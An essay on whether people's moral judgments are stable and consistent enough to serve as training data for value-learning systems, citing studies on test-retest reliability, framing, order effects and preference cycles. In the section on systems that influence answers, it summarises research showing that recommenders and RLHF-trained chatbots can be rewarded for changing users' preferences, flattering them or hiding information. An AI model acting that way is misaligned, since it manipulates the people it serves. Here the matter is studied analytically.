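
### Dilemmas, attitudes and chatbots

Kidney choices might be unusual, because few people have thought about them before. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six dilemmas, including the footbridge case, in which a character can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should make the sacrifice, then rated the same dilemmas six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. After exclusions, 288 people took part in both rounds.

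The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, the same as Helzer and colleagues found in 2017. About half of the ratings changed, and on average 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back, ranging from 8 to 20 percent depending on the dilemma. Still, 46 percent of the participants reversed none of their six judgments.

The 14 percent in this study is the share of ratings that reversed between two answers, which is a different measure from the 14 percent instability on the hardest of Boerstler's pairs. Someone who disagrees with herself 14 percent of the time gives her usual answer about 92 percent of the time, so these people were more stable than they may seem. Another 11 percent or so of the ratings moved to or from "neither" on the scale, an option that participants in the kidney studies did not have.

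*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* uses these results to argue against intuitionism. It claims that if people have incompatible intuitions on different days for no good reason, the process that produces moral intuitions cannot be reliable. This seems too strong. When someone reverses a judgment, at least one of her two answers is wrong, so a reversal rate of 14 percent shows that at least 7 percent of answers were wrong. A process that is right up to 93 percent of the time may be reliable enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for life-and-death decisions. Ross could also reply that he claimed self-evidence only for general principles.

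That reply would be stronger if people were clearly more consistent about general moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with such statements, and the two teams that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite found correlations from 0.46 to 0.82 across its five scales. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to sacrificial dilemmas, this questionnaire and one other. These statements are not Ross's principles, but the results give no reason to think that people answer more consistently when a question is more general.

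People may still be steadier about morality than about other things. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes to 19 topics across five studies and found that the more people saw an attitude as a moral one, the less it changed over time. The size of the effect seemed to vary by topic, but it remained after accounting for how certain people were and how important the topic was to them. This gives some support to Cecchini and colleagues' claim that strong moral judgments are stable. But a person can consistently favour fair kidney allocation and still waver between two patients with good claims.

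Close calls are also hard outside morality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, the rate expected of people who give their usual answer 80 percent of the time. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, barely more than the half expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but companies train chatbots on many comparisons of this kind.

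All the studies of kidney patients and dilemmas covered days or weeks. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, and a hospital might use an allocation rule for ten years.

### Why answers change

A participant's answer may change because of noise, such as a slip or a passing mood, or because of fatigue. It may also change because she is learning what she thinks as she goes along, or because an argument or new information has changed her mind. A system should usually ignore changes caused by noise or fatigue and follow the others, but it has only her choices to tell them apart.

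Accidental choices seem to be rare. In Boerstler's second study, a window let people confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time for every repeated pair. Hurried answers don't explain most of the changes either. On one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They seem to have hesitated, as one would expect if they saw the two patients as nearly equal.

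Some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose A today and B tomorrow without changing their view. But as Boerstler and colleagues note, the choice still matters to the patients.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 people back for a third round to look for changes of mind. The odds that a person would reverse her judgment between the second and third rounds were about five times as high if she had also reversed it between the first and second. If people had changed their judgments for reasons, the new judgments should mostly have lasted. People who reported changing their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it accounted for only about 19 percent of the reversals. Three tests of how reflective or open-minded people are were poor predictors of who would change.

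This is good evidence that most of the changes did not come from reasons, but some may have. An individual case is very hard to judge from only three answers. Suppose someone rejects pushing the man off the footbridge in the first round, then accepts it in the second and third. They may have read some moral philosophy after the first round. But a person who answers "yes" or "no" at random would also switch after the first round and then keep the new answer in two of the eight possible sequences, or 25 percent of the time.

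Fatigue and learning can be even harder to tell apart, because both can predict the same choices. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went by, and gave more weight to the one they cared about most. They may have got tired and looked only at the feature that mattered most to them, in which case a system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have started out unsure and gradually realised that only one or two features mattered to them, in which case their later answers express their values better.

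Spreading sessions over several days could help a little in telling fatigue from learning. A tired person should recover overnight, so if she uses eight features at the start of every session and two by the end, fatigue is the more likely explanation. But boredom with the whole study could build up from one session to the next, which would look like learning.

The least stable participants' answers were also hard to interpret. When the team trained models on these participants' answers from one session, the models tended to make more errors the longer the participants went on answering. This happened for three of the four training sessions. Constant random noise would have kept the error rate level, so either these people's priorities drifted or they answered more carelessly as the study continued.

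Even if researchers knew why a participant's answer changed, they would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate. Suppose a participant's brother starts dialysis between two sessions, and she then gives much more weight to time on the waiting list. She may have understood for the first time what waiting is like, or her worry about her brother may be distorting her judgment. A full record of her thoughts would not settle which is right, because that depends on whether her new concern is a good reason to favour patients who have waited longer.

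### Which answer to use

Suppose Ruth counts one dependent as equal to five years of life in her first session and gives dependents no weight in her last. A system could follow her latest answers, which makes sense if she has concluded that people without children deserve the same chance as parents. It could also keep to her earlier answers, which makes sense if she was paying less attention by the end.

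Averaging the two would count one dependent as two and a half years of life. If Ruth's view stayed the same and both sessions measured it with some error, the average is the best estimate, because the errors partly cancel. But if she changed her mind, the average describes a policy she never held. Keswani and colleagues make a similar point about existing technical methods. Some give more weight to recent choices and others are designed to withstand noise, so a designer needs to know why people's answers changed before choosing between them.

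A designer could also leave out the unstable questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this by testing models only on comparisons where people had called one response "much better". That is reasonable for measuring whether a model has learned clear preferences. It would work badly for kidneys because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, difficult pairs give the most information about where a person switches from choosing one patient to choosing the other. Without those pairs, the system would be guessing in the cases where people disagree and most need a policy.

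Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. This is the most promising option, though people don't always describe themselves accurately. In the dilemma study, some people who said they had changed their mind had given the same ratings as before. In the kidney study, those with the most stable answers seemed to describe their priorities least accurately, naming many features as important but basing their choices on only a few. This difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and it did not appear in two other ways of comparing reports with choices.

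Researchers could also show Ruth both of her answers and ask which one she stands by. If she says she has come to think parenthood is irrelevant, they can assess that reason, which her clicks alone didn't reveal.

### Systems that influence the answers

A survey may change people's values slightly by making them think, but a system they use every day can change them much more. Suppose a hospital installs a program that recommends patients for transplants and then retrains it on the doctors' decisions. If the doctors come to think like the program, its accuracy will rise even though it has learned nothing about what they originally valued. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Lok Chan and others in which people's judgments about kidney allocation varied with the kind and source of feedback they got.

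*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the usual model of a system that acts step by step, a single reward function scores every action. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind (θ), which the system's actions can change. The same action can then score high under a person's reward function today and low under her reward function next year.

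In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob scores the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. The running total for showing him theories is −100, then 0, then +100. So a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have nearly this objective. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run.

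Keeping a system to Bob's original preferences, like using a frozen set of moral judgments, removes its direct incentive to change his mind. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and if he later loses interest, it will try to draw him back. Retraining it from time to time may not help, because while he is a believer he will keep asking for more.

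A system that serves a person's original preferences can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, though he now scores every step at −10.

Following a person's latest judgment has the opposite weakness. If only Bob's final opinion counts, a system can do well by shaping that opinion. Carroll and colleagues see something like this in RLHF, where people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so training can reward the chatbot for flattering them or hiding information. Making a system plan only one step ahead would prevent slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works immediately.

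They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one lets a system follow a plan only if every self the person could become would find the results at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but the only plan that passes in his case is to do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple and assume the system knows every possible self's preferences exactly. They prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would in practice.

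A designer also can't tell from the mathematics which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system is a piano teacher, and Bob is a boy who hates his first lesson but comes to love playing. The teacher has changed what he wants, which was somewhat bad for the boy he was before, but most people would be glad that she did. Bob's scores are the same in both cases, so a designer who wants to allow the piano lessons and forbid the conspiracy theories has to judge that music is worth coming to love.

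## Whether wording and order change the answer

The researchers who repeated their kidney questions described each patient the same way every time. But a survey writer could describe the same patient as 80 percent likely to survive an operation or 20 percent likely to die. If that choice affects who gets the kidney, a system trained on the answers partly learns the survey writer's habits. Asking more people doesn't solve this, because a slanted description pushes most of the people it affects in the same direction.

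### When a changed answer is an error

A framing effect occurs when wording or order changes people's answers although the facts described stay the same. It reveals a mistake only if the two versions match in everything that bears on the right answer, including what a sensible reader would infer from them. If they do match, someone who approves of an act in one version and condemns it in the other must be wrong at least once, even if nobody knows which answer is wrong.

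In the trolley dilemma, a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) varied the wording of such dilemmas in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*. According to Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley if they read that this would save the five than if they read that it would kill the one, even though both groups knew it would do both.

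The most famous case is more open to dispute. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, so 400 people would die under the first program. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72 percent of the first group chose the first program, but only 22 percent of the second group did.

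David Mandel has argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain program then saves 200 or more in one version and 200 or fewer in the other, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. If people read the question this way, they have a good reason to change their choice between versions. Even if the numbers are read as exact, as intended, both options save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average makes no mistake by choosing either. But being indifferent between the options wouldn't explain why the wording moves so many people in the same direction.

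### How large the effects are

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. When different people read the two versions, their answers differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). By a standard conversion, if a yes-or-no question would otherwise split people evenly, about 61 percent would say yes to one version and 39 percent to the other.

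The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and many results were at the usual cut-off for statistical significance. When the team used a standard method to fill in 93 results that might be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22, or about 55 percent versus 45 percent.

Most of this evidence also comes from one puzzle. Of the 243 results that the team sorted by scenario, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used variants. Demaree-Cotton leaves the original study out of her own review because it asked people which program they favoured, not which was morally right. That is a good reason to be cautious about what the disease problem shows about moral intuitions, but it matters less for value learning, where many labels also record which option people favour.

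Order can matter as much as wording, but only in some cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order changed people's answers in a series of dilemmas of a single kind, but had no major effect in two other series. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that order changes judgments only about acts that people normally accept, and only when the previous dilemma involved an act they reject. In Demaree-Cotton's summary of that experiment, 32 percent of participants said the trolley should not be turned when the most acceptable dilemmas came first, and 68 percent said so when the least acceptable came first. The corresponding figures for not pushing a man off a footbridge were 76 and 80 percent. Only 25 people saw each order, so these numbers are rough.

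### Whether expertise helps

A designer might try to avoid the problem by paying moral philosophers to supply the labels. Philosophers who rely on intuitions also hope that experts can avoid it. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that nearly all the early experiments tested people without philosophical training, so they left open whether experts would do better.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree. It also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers who saw the side-effect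 cases first, 62 percent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the other cases first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Ross did, that general principles are more secure than verdicts about cases.

In 2015 the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, gave expertise a better chance to make a difference. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. That half took about twice as long over the trolley problems as the rest.

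Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting a runaway boxcar averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone into the boxcar's path, an effect of d = 0.62. Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The researchers also used two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. In whichever problem they saw first, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble if the description gave the number of deaths, but only 32 percent did if it gave the number of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

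Neither philosophical education nor the enforced reflection measurably reduced these effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had stable opinions on them, were no less affected than other philosophers, though these groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still find it hard to believe that the order of the cases would have changed the ratings of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic work on the trolley problem. The effect on principles was less robust. This time about 60 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect whichever case they saw first.

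The study also gives some evidence against Mandel's explanation of the disease problem. If readers took the numbers as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second. But people who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording split more evenly. Experts on framing also presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact. The two researchers concede that the changes may still be rational for some other reason.

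### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, had argued in 2008 that framing effects refute moral intuitionism. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps, which amount to this:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified unless an inference from other beliefs confirms them.
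2. If framing affects moral intuitions in certain circumstances, they are unreliable there.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without confirmation by inference.

He then extends the conclusion to all moral intuitions. He thinks anyone who has learned about framing effects should assume that any moral intuition may well be false until they have a special reason to trust it. He concludes only that an intuition can't justify a moral belief on its own, not that all moral beliefs are unjustified.

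Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument, but thinks the second is too strong. A frame can influence people's judgments and still rarely reverse them. The relevant measure is how often a frame determines a judgment, meaning that the person would have given the opposite judgment if the frame alone had been different.

She estimates this by subtracting the percentages in published experiments. In one study, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Among participants who read about a sale to a stranger before a sale to a friend, 88 percent rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66 percent of those who read the stories in the opposite order. From this 22-point difference, she infers that order determined about 22 percent of these judgments and did not affect the other 78 percent. Across the significant effects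 in her review, an average of about 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same.

She contrasts this with Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief, which has a 45 percent probability of error. An 80 percent chance that a judgment would survive a change of frame seems to her enough for some initial justification, though McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is too much depends on what is at stake. Her case is a little stronger than these figures suggest because, as with judgments that reverse over time, only half of the judgments that depend on the frame need be wrong. If 20 percent of judgments change with the frame, the error rate could be as low as 10 percent.

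But subtracting percentages gives only the smallest share of people who could have switched. In the car study, 12 percent of people in the first order and 34 percent in the second did not rate lying to the friend as worse, a difference of 22 points. If no one would have given that answer in both orders, the order would have changed the answers of 46 percent. McDonald and colleagues criticise the 80 percent figure because a comparison between two groups hides differences between individuals and doesn't give the probability that a frame determined a particular person's judgment. Demaree-Cotton notes that the data fit both a population in which everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time and one in which a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time.

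### Whether people can know which intuitions to trust

Hermann (2017) objects to applying a general error rate to every moral belief. Suppose a fifth of the thermometers in a hospital are faulty. A nurse has some reason to doubt any thermometer she picks up, but much less reason to doubt one she has just tested. Similarly, a person who knows that framing affects unfamiliar dilemmas needn't doubt her belief that torturing a child is wrong.

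Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that testing the thermometer is the kind of confirmation he asks for. Demaree-Cotton answers that removing a reason for doubt is different from supplying support. Even when the nurse knows that the thermometer works, she learns that her patient has a fever from the reading. Likewise, a person who has dismissed the worry about framing could learn from her intuition that an act is wrong. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* also argues that Sinnott-Armstrong relies on a dubious assumption about how evidence defeats justification. These replies seem to rescue a modest intuitionism, but an engineer still has to test her labels to find out which ones are reliable.

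A designer might start from the classes of judgment that seem robust. Demaree-Cotton points out that in research outside morality, framing effects tend to shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake. She expects everyday moral judgments to hold up better than judgments about dilemmas, though she says this needs testing. But designers mostly run surveys on hard cases, because they don't need surveys for clear ones, such as whether torturing children is wrong.

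A judgment that holds up under one kind of framing may also change under another. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined 46 samples, with 9,672 people, to compare answers to the same moral scenarios in people's native language and in a foreign one. People gave slightly more utilitarian answers in the foreign language (g = 0.23, on much the same scale as d). The effect appeared in dilemmas about personal harm, which usually include the footbridge case, but there was no overall effect in impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. Order has roughly the reverse pattern, since it changes judgments about turning the trolley but barely affects judgments about pushing the man.

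Surroundings affect moral judgments much less than the early experiments suggested. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews studies in which everyone answered the same question but something else varied, such as the smell of the room. In one study, washing one's hands after a disgusting film scene had a large effect on moral judgments (d = −0.85), but a replication found none (d = 0.01). A meta-analysis of 51 experiments on disgust, with 5,102 participants, found an average effect of 0.11, which vanished after correction for publication bias.

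Knobe finds similar stability across groups. In one set of 14 philosophical cases where researchers had suspected a gender difference, men and women clearly differed in only one. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich responded to his earlier work with a list of studies in which groups did differ. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that those differences exist but argues that people's answers in the same studies were still surprisingly alike.

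This evidence does not rebut Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, because Knobe treats framing effects as inconsistency between answers to different questions and doesn't claim that people are consistent. He adds that framing effects seem to appear in many cultures. An engineer can therefore worry less about where people sit when they take her survey, but she can't expect to remove the effects of her wording by recruiting participants from more countries.

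### Testing the questions before using the answers

A designer can test whether wording changes the answers to her own questions. She writes at least two versions of each question, such as one that gives a patient's chance of survival and one that gives the matching chance of death. If a number could be read as a minimum, she adds "exactly". Before collecting any answers, she asks people outside the survey whether the versions describe the same situation and whether any remaining difference ought to matter. If she waits until the versions have produced different answers, she will be tempted to find a difference in meaning that excuses the result.

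She then randomly assigns each person a version and a question order, and sets a limit in advance on how far the answers may differ. The limit should be stricter where mistakes would do more harm. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points. With 200 people per version and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference is also about 10 points, so even identical results would barely show that the true difference is within the limit. With 770 people per version, the margin is about 5 points, and the question passes if the observed difference is no more than 5. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to pass, because a small survey can easily miss a large effect.

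The comparison between groups should use each person's first answer, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered differently once they had seen a similar problem. But this comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If 12 people in a hundred move towards the younger patient when the wording changes and 12 others move away, the totals stay the same although 24 people changed their answers. To detect such changes, the designer shows some participants the other version in a later session. She also shows some the original version again, because people sometimes change their answers to identical questions. If 14 in a hundred change when the wording stays the same and 24 change when it doesn't, the new wording probably accounts for about 10 of the 24 changes.

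She should decide beforehand what to do with a question that fails. Often she can rewrite it to give both descriptions, such as an 80 percent chance that a patient survives and a 20 percent chance that the patient dies, and then test the new version against others. If it fails again, she can treat it like a question whose answers change over time, and either ask people which answer they stand by or drop the question and leave the system to guess.

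Averaging the results from different versions is usually a mistake. Averaging the philosophers' 79 and 32 percent gives the gamble a majority of about 56 percent, but that majority depends on which two descriptions the researchers happened to write. It would be better to record both figures and treat the question as unsettled, so that the system doesn't learn a preference that another wording would have reversed.

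## Whether the answers fit together, in one person and in a group

Even if a designer repeats and rewords her questions and keeps only the answers that stay the same, those answers might still conflict. For example, a participant might choose patient A over B, B over C and C over A in every session and under every wording. No system that ranks the patients can match all three choices. The argument for treating intuitions as fixed data depends on such conflicts not arising.

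### What coherence requires

Judgments are coherent if someone could accept all of them together. One person's choices are coherent if a single ranking fits every choice. Her verdicts about cases are coherent with her principles if the principles support the verdicts. A group's judgments are coherent if combining them by a rule such as majority voting produces results that fit a single collective ranking.

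A person can be coherent in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose three patients need the same kidney:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years on the waiting list | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Nadia thinks a kidney should go to whichever of two patients does better on more of three features: years gained, waiting time and dependents. She chooses A over B because of years gained and waiting time, B over C because of years gained and dependents, and C over A because of waiting time and dependents. Each choice follows from her principle, but no ranking of the three patients is consistent with all three choices.

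Omar chooses patient A over B, B over C, and A over C, which fits a ranking. But he also says hospitals should never favour a patient for having longer to live, and years gained is the only feature that ranks the patients in his order. Omar therefore fails Sidgwick's requirement that intuitions not contradict one another, but checking only his choices would not reveal the conflict.

A principle can conflict with a verdict only if the principle is definite. Ross's principle that doing good counts in favour of an act is compatible with almost any choice between two acts, because it doesn't specify how much anything counts. At the other extreme, a principle can fit any set of verdicts if it can include enough exceptions.

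### From choices to scores

A ranking has to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two patients, the person either ranks one higher or considers their claims equal. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

Surveys usually force people's choices to be complete by requiring each participant to pick someone, and the data record only that pick. Suppose a participant can't decide between two patients, a young teacher and a retired nurse who has waited much longer. If she thought their claims exactly equal, an extra year of life for the teacher should settle the matter. If she still can't decide, she may not have ranked the two at all. Joseph Raz and other philosophers think that some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

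A designer can always turn a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many patients into numerical scores by giving each patient one point for every patient ranked below them. The scores record only the order, so 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as 100, 2 and 1.

When patients' features vary continuously, even a complete and consistent ranking of them may not fit any numerical scale. Suppose someone always prefers the patient with the better chance of survival, however small the difference, and considers age only to break exact ties. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no scale of ordinary numbers can represent this kind of ranking. Each possible chance of survival would need its own stretch of the scale, running from the oldest patient to the youngest, and the scale doesn't have room for that many separate stretches. A system that adds up weighted features can only approximate this person's view,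 by giving survival a very large weight.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences have consistent strengths as well as a consistent order. If a participant picks A over B 60 percent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B over C 70 percent of the time (about 2.33 to 1), the model multiplies the odds and predicts that she will pick A over C about 78 percent of the time (3.5 to 1). If each patient gets one score, the scores that best fit Nadia's three choices are equal, which wrongly implies that she chooses at random.

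### Counting cycles

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a test for cycles in a person's choices. It counts circular triads, in which the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* explains that longer cycles don't need a separate count because each contains at least one circular triad. For example, if someone chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, then choosing C over A completes a circular triad with B, and choosing A over C completes one with D.

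If there are n options and option i wins aᵢ of its comparisons, then

number of circular triads = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)/2

Suppose a participant compares five patients in pairs, and the patients win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. The first term is 5 × 4 × 9 / 12 = 15. The squares of the wins add up to 9 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 24, and half of that is 12, so there are 15 − 12 = 3 circular triads.

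The formula works because a triad is circular unless one patient beats both of the others. Each of the two patients with three wins beats both others in three triads, and the patient with two wins does so in one. So 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the ten triads are not circular, which leaves three that are.

Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest possible number of them. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* gives this maximum as n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five patients the maximum is 5, so this participant scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

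A score of 0.4 is slightly worse than guessing would give on average, though it sounds like partial consistency. Three choices between three patients can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a person who flips coins would make an average of 2.5 circular triads out of ten. This participant made three. In the manual's own example, a dog chose between six foods and, by the same formula, made 5 circular triads out of a possible 8. That is the number expected by chance, but the manual calls it "moderate consistency".

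Five patients are also too few for a useful test. Someone choosing at random would produce no cycles about 12 percent of the time, so even perfect consistency doesn't reach the usual 5 percent significance level. Freedman and her colleagues used eight patients, which works better. Each participant could have made up to 20 circular triads, and guessing would have given 14 on average. According to Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, a person with seven or fewer is significantly more consistent than chance at the 5 percent level.

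A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. Iida notes that food researchers assume the foods can be ranked and use the test to check tasters, while decision analysts assume the judge is competent and use it to check whether the options can be ranked. In a moral survey, neither assumption is safe. Cycles can appear because the options are too close for the person to tell apart, or because the quality being judged doesn't vary along a single dimension, as in Nadia's case.

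One mistaken answer can also create several circular triads. Suppose the participant with three circular triads followed the ranking A, B, C, D, E in every choice except one, where she chose E over A. All three triads include that choice. If she misread the screen on that question, correcting her answer raises her score from 0.4 to 1.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had counted triads only because it was simple and convenient. He instead counted the fewest choices that someone would have to reverse to make their choices form a consistent ranking, which here is one. But the smallest correction isn't always the right one. If E is a child and the participant noticed this only when comparing E with A, then choosing E over A may be her only sound judgment about E, and her other three choices involving E may be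 mistakes.

Researchers outside ethics use cycles to screen respondents. In *Value Propositions of Public Adult Hearing Rehabilitation in Denmark*, Lund, Ordoñez and colleagues (2023) had 173 hearing-aid users each make 210 comparisons between statements about their care. They considered keeping only people who did better than chance, or only people who had no more than 30 percent of the maximum number of circular triads, a limit they call arbitrary.

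Most people might pass such a filter. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, report that choices among goods and sums of money supported transitivity. But *Intransitivity on paired comparisons instruments* (1977), which tested 634 students on jobs, partners and food, found that the amount of intransitivity varied by topic, so a designer needs to measure it for moral questions too.

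### Random and systematic cycles

Someone who finds three patients nearly equal will sometimes produce a cycle by accident. If she answers again next week, the cycle may disappear or run the other way, whereas Nadia's would come back every time. Researchers can't tell the two kinds of cycle apart from one round of answers, so they have to repeat all three comparisons many times.

A common criterion is weak stochastic transitivity. If a person picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she should also pick A over C at least half the time. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies this criterion to worms choosing between smells.

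In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tried to produce systematic cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble's prize was 25 cents smaller than the last, and its chance of winning was 1/24 higher. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, where the difference in chance was easy to see.

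Tversky selected eight of 18 students because their first answers leaned toward intransitive choices, then had them choose from each pair 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain under his statistical test. Because he selected the students this way, the experiment shows that such people exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that even results like these may not reveal an intransitive preference. Suppose a woman ranks three patients A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Her ranking is transitive every day, but over a month she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

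Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a circle, so if a person always answers from some ranking, even if the ranking changes, the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2. This woman's frequencies add up to exactly 2. Someone who made each of the three choices 80 percent of the time would have a total of 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could explain. They reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that change.

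This supports transitivity but not the use of intuitions as fixed data, since a person whose ranking changes from day to day has the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found in kidney choices. How a designer should handle a cycle depends on the total. If it is below 2, the designer can ask which ranking the participant stands by. If it is clearly above 2, asking for a ranking may force the participant to abandon something they consistently believe.

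### Whether a cycle has to be a mistake

If there is a correct ranking of patients, every circular triad contains at least one wrong answer. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued, most fully in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), that there may not always be one, because "better than" may not be transitive. One of his arguments, which builds on work by Stuart Rachels, goes roughly like this:

1. A pain is worse than a slightly more intense one if it lasts twice as long.
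2. A series of small steps leads from torture to the itch of a mosquito bite.
3. So if "worse than" is transitive, a long enough period of mild itching is worse than two years of torture.
4. But no period of mild itching, however long, is worse than two years of torture.
5. So either "worse than" is not transitive, or one of the other premises is false.

Temkin explains how transitivity could fail. If the considerations that matter depend on which two options someone is comparing, duration may decide between similar pains, while the difference in kind between torture and itching decides between the extremes. The pairwise judgments then need not form a consistent ranking.

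John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, we know that Ann is taller than Cat without measuring them against each other. This works because a person's height doesn't depend on whom she is compared with. Temkin doubts that the goodness of outcomes is independent of comparison in this way, so the analogy with height assumes much of what he disputes.

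The intuition about itching may be the weakest part of the argument. If pain starts at an intensity of 100 and falls by one point at each step, it takes 99 steps to reach 1. Two years doubled 99 times is about 10³⁰ years, which nobody can imagine. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore have also suggested that people reach such cycles by ignoring small differences, as Tversky's students did with small differences in probability. If so, the judgments about neighbouring pains are less trustworthy than they seem.

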